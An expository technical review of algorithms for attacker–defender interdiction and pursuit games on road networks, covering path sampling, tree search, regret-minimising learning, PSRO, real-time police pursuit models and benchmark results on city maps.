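Drawing a path by choosing evenly among the exits at each junction doesn't make all paths equally likely. Suppose one road leads from the source straight to the target, and another leads to a junction with three roads to the target. The direct path then has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

In larger networks the bias can be extreme. Suppose a graph has 20 nodes in a fixed order and a one-way edge from each node to every later one. A path drawn uniformly from all 262,144 paths between the first node and the last has ten edges on average. Choosing among the outgoing edges with equal probability at each node gives paths with only 3.5 edges on average, and it selects the one-edge path with probability 1/19.

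If the graph has no cycles, a computer can correct this by counting the paths from each node to the target and choosing each exit with probability proportional to the number of paths through it. In the small example, the direct road then has probability 1/4 and the road to the junction 3/4.

If there are cycles, counting the paths is usually too slow. In 1976, Donald Knuth described a correction that keeps the simple draw but weights each path by 1 divided by the probability of drawing it, so that weighted averages over the sample estimate averages over all paths. The weight is the product of the numbers of exits available at each step. An exit is available if the traveler can still reach the target through it without repeating a junction. The direct path in the example has weight 2, and the others have weight 2 × 3 = 6.

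The average weight estimates the number of paths. In this example, the average is 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 6 = 4. Knuth used this method to estimate that a grid with ten blocks per side has 1.6 × 10²⁴ corner-to-corner paths, and the exact count is 1.57 × 10²⁴.

A uniform sample isn't necessarily the most useful one. On that grid, only 184,756 paths go directly towards the target, and the chance that a uniform draw picks one of them is about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁸. Nearly every sampled path is long and winding, and crosses many streets that could have a checkpoint. A defender who prepares for such paths will underestimate an attacker who takes a short one.

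### Tree search for patrols

Instead of fixing the sampling probabilities in advance, a program can adjust them as it learns which routes do well. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, review a family of methods that run random simulations and store statistics on each action to guide later simulations. A common version, called UCT, chooses the move with the highest value of

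average payoff so far + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and *c* sets how much it explores. For example, after 100 visits, one move has averaged 0.6 over 80 trials and another 0.5 over 20. With *c* = 1, their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the program tries the second move next.

In *A Monte Carlo Tree Search approach to finding efficient patrolling schemes*, Karwowski and Mańdziuk use UCT to plan patrols for guards in a warehouse or factory. The guards and the attacker move at the same time without seeing each other, and the game isn't zero-sum. The attacker knows the probability of each patrol route but not which route the guards will take that day.

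In one of their examples, a thief walks around a building either clockwise or counterclockwise, and the guard can cover only one route. The clockwise route leads to a room worth 30 to the thief, and the counterclockwise route to a room worth 20. The guard leaves the clockwise route open with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6, so the thief expects 12 either way.

A search tree has a separate branch for every path, so it can represent strategies with memory, which all-or-nothing payoffs may require. The program stores only the parts of the tree it visits.

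*Stackelberg Equilibrium Approximation in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Karwowski and Mańdziuk, 2019) presents a later version that uses tree search to sample attacker strategies. For each one, it builds a defender strategy against which the sampled strategy is a best response. On interception games played on graphs, the method found optimal defender strategies in the vast majority of test cases. It used much less memory than two exact methods, and its running time grew more slowly. But simulations alone don't provide bounds like those of the double oracle, so a user whose map is too large for exact methods would need another way to check the result.

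### Learning from repeated play

In other methods, the two players play many rounds and adjust their mixtures after each one. A player's regret is the difference between their total payoff and what the best single pure strategy would have earned over the same rounds.

Let *P* be the attacker's average payoff per round. Let *U* be the average payoff the best fixed path would have earned, which is also the best-response payoff against the defender's average play. *U* equals *P* plus the attacker's average regret. The lowest payoff *L* that any allocation achieves against the attacker's average play equals *P* minus the defender's average regret. The equilibrium gap *U* − *L* therefore equals the sum of the average regrets. If both regrets per round shrink towards zero, the average strategies approach equilibrium.

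The multiplicative weights method achieves this by giving every path a weight, initially 1, and choosing paths with probability proportional to their weights. After each round it updates each weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss).

Here η controls how quickly the weights change. With *N* paths and losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret after *T* rounds is at most ln *N*/η + η*T*/8, which is √(*T* ln *N* / 2) for the best η. For 2²⁰ paths, about 2,800 rounds are enough to bring the average regret down to 0.05. A direct implementation, though, needs a weight for every path.

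*Path Kernels and Multiplicative Updates* (Takimoto and Warmuth, 2003) showed how to store weights on the edges instead. If a path's loss is the sum of the losses on its edges, the exponential of the sum is a product with one factor per edge. The program therefore multiplies each edge's weight *w*(*e*) by exp(−η × loss on *e*), and the weight of a path is the product of its edge weights.

To draw a path from a graph without cycles, the program works backwards from the target. It sets *Z*(target) = 1 and computes, for every other node *u*,

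*Z*(*u*) = Σ *w*(*e*) *Z*(*u*′), summed over the edges *e* from *u* to *u*′.

At node *u*, it then chooses edge *e* with probability *w*(*e*)*Z*(*u*′)/*Z*(*u*). The *Z* terms cancel along a path, so the probability of drawing that path is its weight divided by *Z*(source), as the method requires. If every edge has weight 1, *Z* counts paths and every path is equally likely.

### Why the losses have to add up

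The two-fork example shows the problem with an all-or-nothing payoff. The defender covers the upper side at both forks in round 1 and the lower side at both in round 2. With η = ln 2, a loss of 1 halves a path's weight.

| Attacker's route | Weight if every meeting costs 1 | Weight if only the first meeting counts |
|---|---|---|
| upper, upper | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| upper, lower | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| lower, upper | 1/4 | 1/4 |
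| lower, lower | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The last column favours staying on one side, which is the attacker's equilibrium strategy, and the preference becomes stronger if the defender keeps alternating. But no set of edge weights can produce that column. The two routes that stay on one side together use each of the four roads once, and so do the two that switch. If each route's weight is the product of its edge weights, the two pairs must have the same product of weights, but in the last column these products are 1/4 and 1/16.

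This problem doesn't arise with one target and one checkpoint, because no path can meet two checkpoints in the same round. *Sampling Equilibria* (Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use multiplicative weights in some other games with exponentially many actions without listing them all, but its methods also rely on the structure of the game.

### Following the leader, with noise

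*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) gives a method that needs only a shortest-path routine. The "leader" is the path with the lowest total loss so far. Always following the leader is a mistake because an opponent can predict the choice. With two parallel roads, a defender could guard the leader and catch the attacker in every round, even though an attacker who stuck to either road would get through about half the time.

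The method, called follow the perturbed leader, adds a random number between 0 and 1/ε to each edge's total loss. It then takes the shortest path and draws new random numbers for the next round. More noise makes the choice harder to predict, but it also takes longer to abandon a bad path. The expected total loss is at most

loss of the best fixed path + ε*RAT* + *D*/ε.

*D* is the largest number of edges that can lie on exactly one of two paths. *R* is the largest possible loss on a path in one round, and *A* is the largest possible total loss over all edges in one round. With the best choice of ε, the regret is at most 2√(*DRAT*).

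On the road with 20 forks, when each meeting with the patrol counts as a loss of 1, *D* is 40 and *R* and *A* are both 20. The bound guarantees an average regret of at most 1 per round after 64,000 rounds. Multiplicative weights needs about 2,800 rounds for the same guarantee.

This method also depends on additive losses. After the two rounds in the table, every road has a total loss of 1, so all four routes tie at 2. Under the all-or-nothing payoff, however, routes that stay on one side have been caught once, and routes that switch sides have been caught twice. Finding the true leader means finding the path that the fewest past allocations stop, which is the attacker's NP-hard best-response problem.

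Using an approximate search instead gives a much weaker guarantee. If the search can return a path with up to α times the loss of the best path, Kalai and Vempala's general bound on the total loss over *T* rounds is about α^*T* times the optimum. For an error of 10 percent and 100 rounds, that factor is almost 14,000. They prove better bounds for some approximation algorithms with a special property.

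### Adding noise to the double oracle

Noise can also reduce the number of rounds in best-response methods. *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (Dziwoki and Horčík, 2025) cites a proof by Hazan and Koren that any method using only exact best responses needs at least about √*N* rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, in some games with *N* pure strategies. Dziwoki and Horčík show that if both players respond to the opponent's past play with suitable noise added to the payoff of every pure strategy, the expected number of rounds grows only as ln *N*/ε² for an equilibrium gap of ε. With this noise, each response is a random draw from the multiplicative weights distribution.

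They also add noise to the double oracle. In the game where the higher of two numbers wins 1, unfavourable tie-breaking can make the ordinary double oracle go through all 2²⁰ numbers. With noise, the expected number of rounds is at most about 56. On random payoff tables, however, noise didn't speed up the double oracle, and too much noise slowed it down.

Drawing a separate random number for every path is impractical, so Dziwoki and Horčík also tested adding noise to edge costs. One player looked for the shortest path across a grid, and the other chose one edge and multiplied its cost by ten. The noise reduced the number of rounds as the grid grew, but their theorem doesn't cover this version.

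### Weights for the shorter list

Hellerstein and colleagues' algorithm keeps weights only for the player with few strategies. They tested it on a game in which a hider puts an object in one of *n* boxes and a searcher opens them in any order, with a known cost for each box. The searcher has *n*! possible orders, but can easily find the best response by dividing each box's probability of containing the object by its cost and ordering the boxes from the highest ratio to the lowest.

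The hider starts with equal probabilities. After the searcher responds with order *j*, the program multiplies the probability of each box *i* by

1 + η*C*(*i*, *j*)/*M*

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *C*(*i*, *j*) is the total cost of finding the object in box *i*, and *M* is the highest such cost for order *j*. Boxes that take longer to reach therefore become more likely hiding places. At the end, the searcher mixes the orders used, giving each a weight of 1/*M* for every round in which it appeared. The hider uses the mixture from the round with the highest expected search cost.

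Hellerstein and colleagues compared this with an older multiplicative weights algorithm by Freund and Schapire. The older algorithm guarantees an absolute error, and converting that to a percentage error requires a lower bound on the value of the game. Hellerstein's group tried a simple bound and a better one. The table gives the average number of rounds for games with ten boxes and costs up to 100.

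| | Hellerstein and colleagues | Freund and Schapire, simple bound | Freund and Schapire, better bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 50% accuracy | 14 | 53 | 24 |
| Stopped, with 50% guaranteed | 340 | 2,894 | 493 |
| Reached 10% accuracy | 300 | 897 | 394 |
| Stopped, with 10% guaranteed | 6,944 | some runs over three hours | 6,606 |

Here, 10% accuracy means that the searcher's guaranteed maximum cost is at most 10% above the hider's guaranteed minimum. The new algorithm reached each level of accuracy sooner, but both algorithms kept running long afterwards because their stopping rules rely on worst-case theory. A program that calculates both guarantees as it runs could stop much earlier.

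The same approach works for a single checkpoint on 600 streets and a target worth 1. The program keeps 600 weights, and the attacker responds with a shortest path. By the regret bound above, about 1,300 rounds are enough for an error of 0.05. With two checkpoints there are 179,700 allocations, which a computer can still store. But every allocation keeps a positive weight, so an exact search for the attacker's best path has to account for all of them.

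## Neural networks that build a path step by step

When losses don't add up over edges, multiplicative weights needs a separate weight for every path. A neural network can store a mixed strategy in much less space. Its input is the path so far, and its output is a probability for each junction the attacker could visit next. To sample a path, a program starts at the source and repeatedly picks the next junction at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the path, until the path ends at a target. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

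On the road with two forks, suppose the network gives the upper road a probability of 0.5 at the first fork. At the second fork, it gives the upper road a probability of 0.9 if the attacker took the upper road at the first, and 0.1 otherwise. The two routes that stay on one side then have a probability of 0.45 each, and the two that switch have 0.05 each. Because the network's input includes the earlier turn, the second choice can depend on the first, as an all-or-nothing payoff may require.

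In *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization*, Zhuang and colleagues use one network for each player. The attacker's network has only as many outputs as the largest number of roads at any junction. At each step, the program rules out junctions that the path has already visited or that no longer lead to a target. The defender's network places the checkpoints one at a time, taking the positions chosen so far as input.

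A table with separate probabilities for every partial path would be at least as long as the list of paths, so the network has to use the same parameters for many partial paths. The network may therefore be unable to represent the equilibrium, and even if it can, training may not find the equilibrium. It is easy to sample a path from the network or compute the probability of a given path, but finding the opponent's best response is as hard as before.

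### Learned responses in the double oracle

Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. PSRO is a double oracle algorithm that replaces the exact best-response search with reinforcement learning. Each entry on a player's list is a policy, usually a trained network, which may choose actions at random or react to new information. In every round, the algorithm plays the listed policies against each other to fill in the payoff table and solves the restricted game. It then trains a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, and adds both policies to the lists.

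The exact double oracle ends at an equilibrium because its oracles search every strategy. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (Frost, Amir and Bopardikar, 2026) explains that if the oracles are inexact but each response is always within ε of the best one, neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies once the algorithm stops. But ε isn't known for reinforcement learning, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

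In Frost and colleagues' own game, a team of attackers tries to reach flags on a map while defenders try to intercept them. The defenders all follow one fixed rule, such as heading for the nearest attacker, but the defending side can change where each one goes by hiding parts of the map from it. The attacking side has only three fixed rules, so a computer can find its best response by checking them all. The defending side has too many options to check, so a trained network chooses which parts of the map to hide.

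On a street map with 200 junctions, this reduced the average number of flags captured from 1.40 to 0.65 over ten random starting arrangements. If a defending strategy allows no captures, no other strategy can do better, assuming the simulated payoffs are accurate. For some of the arrangements where flags were still captured, Frost and colleagues could not tell whether a better strategy existed.

### Simulating only part of the payoff table

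When both players choose fixed routes, a computer finds the payoff by checking whether the routes meet. If policies randomise or react, it has to simulate many games for each pair of policies. Zhuang and colleagues tested PSRO with 20 rounds and 1,000 simulated games per pair. A run that starts with one policy per player ends with 21 each, so the payoff table has 441 entries and takes 441,000 games to fill.

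Many of these entries may not matter, according to *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026). Suppose the attacker uses only two of 21 policies in the solution of an estimated table. The defender's expected payoff from any policy is then an average over those two columns, so errors in the other 19 do not affect how much the defender could gain by switching. An older bound limits each player's possible gain to twice the largest error anywhere in the table. The new bound weights each error by the probability that the opponent uses the corresponding policy.

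If the players have *n*_D and *n*_A policies and use *s*_D and *s*_A of them with positive probability, the number of entries that matter is

*n*_D*s*_A + *n*_A*s*_D − *s*_D*s*_A.

If each player has 21 policies, this is 80 of the 441 entries when both mix two policies, and 360 when both mix twelve. In the four-road game, both players use all six of their strategies, so it is the whole table.

The entries that matter depend on the equilibrium, which depends on the table. Lanier and colleagues therefore train a model on the payoffs simulated so far to predict the missing ones, and solve many plausible versions of the table. They then simulate an entry that the solutions use often and whose predicted payoff is uncertain. Occasionally they pick an entry at random, because the model can fail to distinguish two policies with very different payoffs.

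The method was tested on artificial games with payoffs between 0 and 1, with 5 percent of the payoff table simulated in each of twelve rounds. The results table gives the larger of the two players' possible gains after the last round.

| Method | Games simulated | Game with supports of two | Game with supports of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' selection | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
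| Random selection, no predictions | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

Full simulation was clearly better than the new method with supports of twelve, but with supports of two the difference could be due to chance.

The method also did best at the smallest budgets on two simulators of attacks on computer networks. But Lanier and colleagues measured the possible gains there only within fixed lists of six or seven policies per player, so a policy outside the lists could still exploit the solution.

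### Why an estimated gap is too small

Any gap measured with trained or preselected opponents has this weakness, and it can underestimate the equilibrium gap but never overestimate it. As before, let *U* be the attacker's payoff when the attacker plays a true best response, and *L* the attacker's payoff when the defender does. A trained attacker is one of the possible attackers, so its payoff *u* is at most *U*. Likewise, the payoff *l* that a trained defender concedes is at least *L*. The estimate *u* − *l* is therefore at most the equilibrium gap *U* − *L*.

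For example, if the trained attacker earns 0.55 and the trained defender concedes 0.45, the estimated gap is 0.10. If the true best responses would give 0.80 and 0.40, the real gap is 0.40. Sampling also adds error in both directions. A success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.016 after 1,000 games. Playing more games reduces this error but doesn't correct the underestimate caused by a weak test opponent, and training that opponent less makes a strategy look better.

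*GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source platform, first released in January 2025, for testing algorithms for games in which police units pursue an attacker through a road network. One simple rule for the police sends each unit towards the most threatened exit it can reach fastest. On a map of Mumbai with real road lengths, police following this rule caught each of two attackers that also followed simple rules in all 1,000 games. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, they succeeded in 2.9 percent of games.

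### When the police can follow the attacker's position

In most of the games so far, the players learn nothing new until the game ends. But police chasing a car may receive its position every few seconds from a GPS tracker on the vehicle. *Optimal Interdiction of Urban Criminals with the Aid of Real-Time Information* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) models this as a network pursuit game called NEST. The attacker secretly chooses a path to an exit and can't see the police. The police units see each step the attacker takes and can respond with their next move. They win if any unit is at the same junction as the attacker at the same time.

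This information can greatly improve the defender's chances. Suppose two roads leave the attacker's starting point, each leading through one junction to its own exit, and a single police unit is one step away from both exits. Without a tracker, the unit has to guess and catches the attacker half the time. With one, it waits for the attacker's first step, moves to the matching exit and always catches the attacker. With *n* such roads, guessing works 1/*n* of the time, while the tracker still guarantees a capture.

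However, it also makes the list of strategies much longer, because a pure strategy must specify a move for every route the police might observe. Suppose the attacker has two choices at each step and a police unit has three. Over four steps, a unit that observes nothing has 3⁴ = 81 plans. A unit that observes the attacker needs a move for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible histories, so it has 3¹⁵, or about 14 million plans. Over ten steps, the unit has 59,049 plans if it observes nothing and about 10⁴⁸⁸ if it observes the attacker.

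Zhang and colleagues use flows to avoid listing plans. They define a state as the positions of all police units together with the attacker's route so far. For each state and each joint move, the linear program has a variable for the probability that the police reach the state and make that move, if the attacker takes that state's route. The variables for the moves out of a state add up to the probability of reaching it. If the attacker has several possible next steps, the same probability flows into each of the resulting states, because the police don't control which step the attacker takes.

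The program maximises *v*, with one constraint for each attacker path requiring the probability of capture on that path to be at least *v*. It is usually too large to write down. For example, ten units with four moves each have over a million joint moves in a single state. Zhang and colleagues also prove that computing an equilibrium of NEST is NP-hard.

The algorithm starts with only the initial state and adds the states and moves that occur in the defender's best responses. To find a best response, it searches the possible joint moves and skips those that can't beat the best one found so far. A unit that can meet the attacker anywhere on a path can also follow the rest of it to the exit in time, so a unit that can't reach the exit in time can't intercept the attacker on that path. The total probability of the paths whose exits the units can still reach in time is therefore an upper limit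 on the chance of catching the attacker after a given move.

Suppose the attacker chooses among three paths with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search has found a move that catches the attacker with probability 0.6. Another move leaves the police able to reach only the second and third paths. The probability of catching the attacker after that move is at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the search skips it and all the moves that could follow it.

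A faster version reuses solutions between similar situations. If two units are certain to catch the attacker from their current positions, the same moves work wherever the other units are. This version also adds several responses per round. On a map of Manhattan with 702 junctions, four police units and seven exits, it solved the game exactly for time limits long enough that extra time no longer changed the probability of capture.

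### Five learning methods on the same maps

Researchers then developed learning methods for larger pursuit games. CFR-MIX (2021) minimises regret at each decision and builds the police team's strategy from separate strategies for each unit. NSG-NFSP (2021) trains one network to respond to the opponent and another to imitate the average of its own past play. NSGZero (2022) uses networks to guide a tree search like those in the last section. Pretrained PSRO (2023) trains the police network against a variety of attackers before the PSRO loop begins, so that new responses don't have to be trained from scratch. Grasper (2024) trains a network to produce a police policy from a game's map and starting positions, and PSRO then refines that policy.

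The GraphChase team ran all five on small grid games with four police units and a known game value. In one game on a grid of 5 by 5 junctions, the attacker has four exits, but the police can get to two of them first. Only one unit can reach either of the other two in time, and it has to guess which one the attacker will choose, so the best possible capture probability is 0.5.

The scores are estimates, and apart from sampling error they can only be too favourable to the police. For each exit, the team sampled several paths at random, averaged the police's results over them, and took the exit with the lowest average. If the police catch the attacker every time on one path to an exit and 40 percent of the time on another, that exit's score is 0.70, but an attacker who knows the police strategy would take the second path and be caught only 40 percent of the time.

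| Method | 7 × 7 grid, best possible 0.5 | 7 × 7 grid, best possible 1 | 5 × 5 grid, best possible 0.5 | 5 × 5 grid, best possible 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained PSRO | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Grasper | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| NSGZero | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| NSG-NFSP | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| CFR-MIX | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The GraphChase team suggests that CFR-MIX did badly on the larger grid because separate strategies for each unit can't express close teamwork. On real maps, the other four methods differed much more.

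| Map | Junctions | Time steps | Grasper | Pretrained PSRO | NSGZero | NSG-NFSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House | 65 | 7 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.854 |
| Mumbai | 71 | 8 | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.998 | 0.701 |
| Singapore | 158 | 12 | 0.997 | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.800 |
| Scotland Yard | 200 | 9 | 0.988 | 0.157 | 0.998 | 0.553 |
| Times Square | 242 | 16 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
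| Manhattan | 620 | 13 | 0.590 | 0.131 | 0.006 | 0.411 |

NSGZero was nearly perfect on four maps but almost useless in Manhattan, where Grasper's score suggests that the police can do far better. In Times Square, either all four methods failed or the police have no chance. The paper doesn't give the exact value for each map, which would settle the question.

The trained policies also did badly when the game changed. On a grid where the police can always catch the attacker within a limit of four steps, raising the limit to eight cut Pretrained PSRO's score from 0.996 to 0.077 and Grasper's from 0.989 to 0.195. With random travel times on the roads, both scores fell from about 0.98, to 0.11 for Pretrained PSRO and 0.26 for Grasper. The longer limit or random travel times could make the game harder even for an optimal defender, which may explain some of the drop.

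With the networks, the defender's strategies no longer have to be listed, but all of these methods still list the attacker's simple paths before training begins. On a grid of 30 by 30 junctions, a run was still listing paths after two days. None of the methods could finish training on a grid of 100 by 100 in several days.

### A loss that needs no best response

Zhuang and colleagues' tree method uses networks for both players and never lists the paths. It applies to the checkpoint game, in which neither player observes anything along the way. The method adjusts both networks step by step until all of a player's strategies do equally well by a certain measure, rather than training best responses as PSRO does.

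That measure is a cost. For strategy *k*, let *u*(*k*) be its expected payoff to the player against the opponent's mixture, and let *x*(*k*) be the probability that the player uses it. The cost is

*c*(*k*) = −*u*(*k*) + τ ln *x*(*k*),

where τ is a small positive number. The second term makes rarely used strategies cheaper, so that none disappears completely. All the costs are equal exactly when *x*(*k*) is proportional to e^(*u*(*k*)/τ). With τ = 0.1, a strategy that earns 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely. With τ = 0.01, it is about 22,000 times as likely.

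If the costs are equal for both players, the strategies are close to an equilibrium of the original game. A player with *N* strategies can gain at most τ ln *N* by switching to another strategy. With 92 paths, 121 allocations and τ = 0.05, the equilibrium gap is at most 0.47, and this bound shrinks in proportion to τ. Zhuang and colleagues start with τ = 0.05 and reduce it by 30 percent at regular intervals during training.

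To train a network, a program needs a loss function, whose slope determines how to change the network's parameters. In large games, it can only estimate the slope from random samples, and the estimates should be right on average. Gemp (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, proposed the first loss function for approximate equilibria that allows such unbiased estimates. It reaches its minimum when the costs are equal, but the estimates vary so much that they can slow down training. Meng and colleagues reduced this variation in 2025 with the Nash Advantage Loss, which Zhuang and colleagues adopted. For each player it is

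Σ [*c*(*k*) − *c̄*] *x*(*k*), summed over the player's strategies,

where *c̄* is an average of the costs. The program treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the slope, so the slope for *x*(*k*) is simply *c*(*k*) − *c̄*. Training lowers the probability of strategies that cost more than average and raises the probability of those that cost less. All the slopes are zero exactly when all the costs are equal.

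For example, suppose an attacker takes a northern road with probability 0.8 and a southern road with probability 0.2. The defender guards the northern road 70 percent of the time and the southern one otherwise. The target is worth 1, and a caught attacker gets nothing. With τ = 0.1, the costs are

north: −0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.8 = −0.32

south: −0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = −0.86

The average cost, weighted by the attacker's probabilities, is −0.43. The slopes are therefore 0.11 for the northern road and −0.43 for the southern one, and training shifts probability to the southern road. With this average, the loss is zero for every mixture, so its value does not show whether training is making progress.

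### From whole paths to single steps

The original method has a separate output *x*(*k*) for each strategy. In the tree method, *x*(*k*) is a product of step probabilities, and the chain rule of calculus converts the slope for a path into slopes for its steps. Suppose a path has step probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, and its cost is 0.4 below average. If the second probability rises by a small amount, the path's probability rises by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 times that amount. The path therefore contributes −0.4 × 0.125 = −0.05 to the slope for the second step. The full slope for that step is the sum of the contributions from all paths that begin with the same two steps.

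Zhuang and colleagues prove that the slopes for all steps are zero exactly when the slopes for all paths are zero. If all path slopes are zero, so are all step slopes, because each step's slope is a weighted sum of path slopes. For the converse, they look at each path's last step. The tree has a separate branch for every partial path, so only one complete path uses that last step. The step's slope is therefore the path's slope times the probabilities of the earlier steps. If those probabilities are positive and the step's slope is zero, the path's slope must also be zero.

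The proof treats every step probability as a separate variable, but a real network uses the same parameters for many partial paths. Training can therefore get stuck before the path slopes reach zero.

This can happen when the network becomes too sure of one choice. Networks turn their raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. The effect of a raw output on its own probability *q* is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 when *q* = 0.5 but only 0.001 when *q* = 0.999. Each training step samples only about 100 games, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so a path that happens to succeed a few times can quickly reach a probability near 1. Later failures then hardly change that probability.

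Zhuang and colleagues address this with a procedure called sample-and-prune. The program draws a path from the network, removes it from the options, draws a second path, and trains the network only on the second. A path with probability 0.95 is drawn first 95 percent of the time, so it is excluded from 95 percent of the updates and the network can train on other paths. The second draw also gives considerable weight to a uniform choice among the remaining paths.

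To correct for uneven sampling, the program divides each result by the probability of the second draw. This leaves out the chance that the first draw removed the path, so on average the estimated slope for path *k* is too small by a factor of 1 − *x*(*k*), although Zhuang and colleagues state that the estimates are unbiased. The slopes are still all zero at the same point, so training still has the same target solution.

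### How well the tree method works

The smallest test map had 16 junctions, 92 attacker paths and two checkpoints with 11 possible positions each, for 121 combinations. The tree method ended almost as close to equilibrium as the original method, which lists all strategies. Zhuang and colleagues also compared it with PSRO on this map, giving both the same number of simulated games.

| Games simulated | Tree method: minutes | Tree method: equilibrium gap | PSRO: minutes | PSRO: equilibrium gap |
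|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 4 | 0.168 | 17 | 0.763 |
| 1,200,000 | 12 | 0.121 | 53 | 0.490 |
| 2,000,000 | 19 | 0.070 | 88 | 0.476 |

These gaps are exact because the computer can check every path and allocation. For a game this small, a linear program would find the exact equilibrium almost at once, so the test is useful only for comparing learning methods.

Larger tests used a map with 64 junctions and 300 edges. With one checkpoint and paths of up to 8, 9 or 10 steps, the attacker had 1,955, 6,468 or 20,029 paths. Another test had two checkpoints with 150 possible positions each, so the defender had 22,500 combinations and the attacker had 513 paths. The tree method reached about the same gap as the method that lists everything, but sooner. PSRO did much worse in every case. Without sample-and-prune, the tree method stopped improving at a worse solution in the test with two checkpoints.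 In a separate series with two to five checkpoints, each with ten possible positions, the gap stayed between 0.032 and 0.038.

The results depend heavily on the training settings. Zhuang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of the starting value of τ, how often it falls and by how much. On the smallest map, the final gap ranged from 0.028 to 0.302. A user can choose good settings there by measuring the gap, but can't do this on a map too large for the gap to be measured.

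The largest test used a map with 10,000 junctions, 31,660 edges and one checkpoint, and allowed paths of up to 100 steps. The method that lists all strategies can't run on this map, and Zhuang and colleagues considered the equilibrium gap impractical to compute. They instead played four attackers against four defenders, with 1,000 games for each pair. On each side, one player was trained with the tree method and one with PSRO, and the other two were untrained versions that moved at random. Training took about four days for the tree method and two weeks for PSRO.

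| Attacker | Success against the tree method's defender | Success against the other three defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Tree method | 75.0% | 99.4–99.8% |
| PSRO | 67.6% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Untrained, tree method | 72.6% | 99.3–99.6% |
| Untrained, PSRO | 72.4% | 98.9–99.6% |

The tree method's defender was clearly the best of the four, and PSRO's defender was no better than a random one. The evidence for the tree method's attacker is much weaker. Against the only defender that regularly stopped attackers, it did 2.4 percentage points better than an untrained attacker, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 games per pair.

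The 75 percent is also a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against the best defender, because none of the four attackers trained specifically against that defender's final strategy. But this game has a single checkpoint, so a shortest-path search with a 100-step limit would find the attacker's exact best response to each defender. All targets in this test are worth the same, so a minimum cut would also give the exact value of the game, unless the step limit rules out some of the routes the cut relies on.
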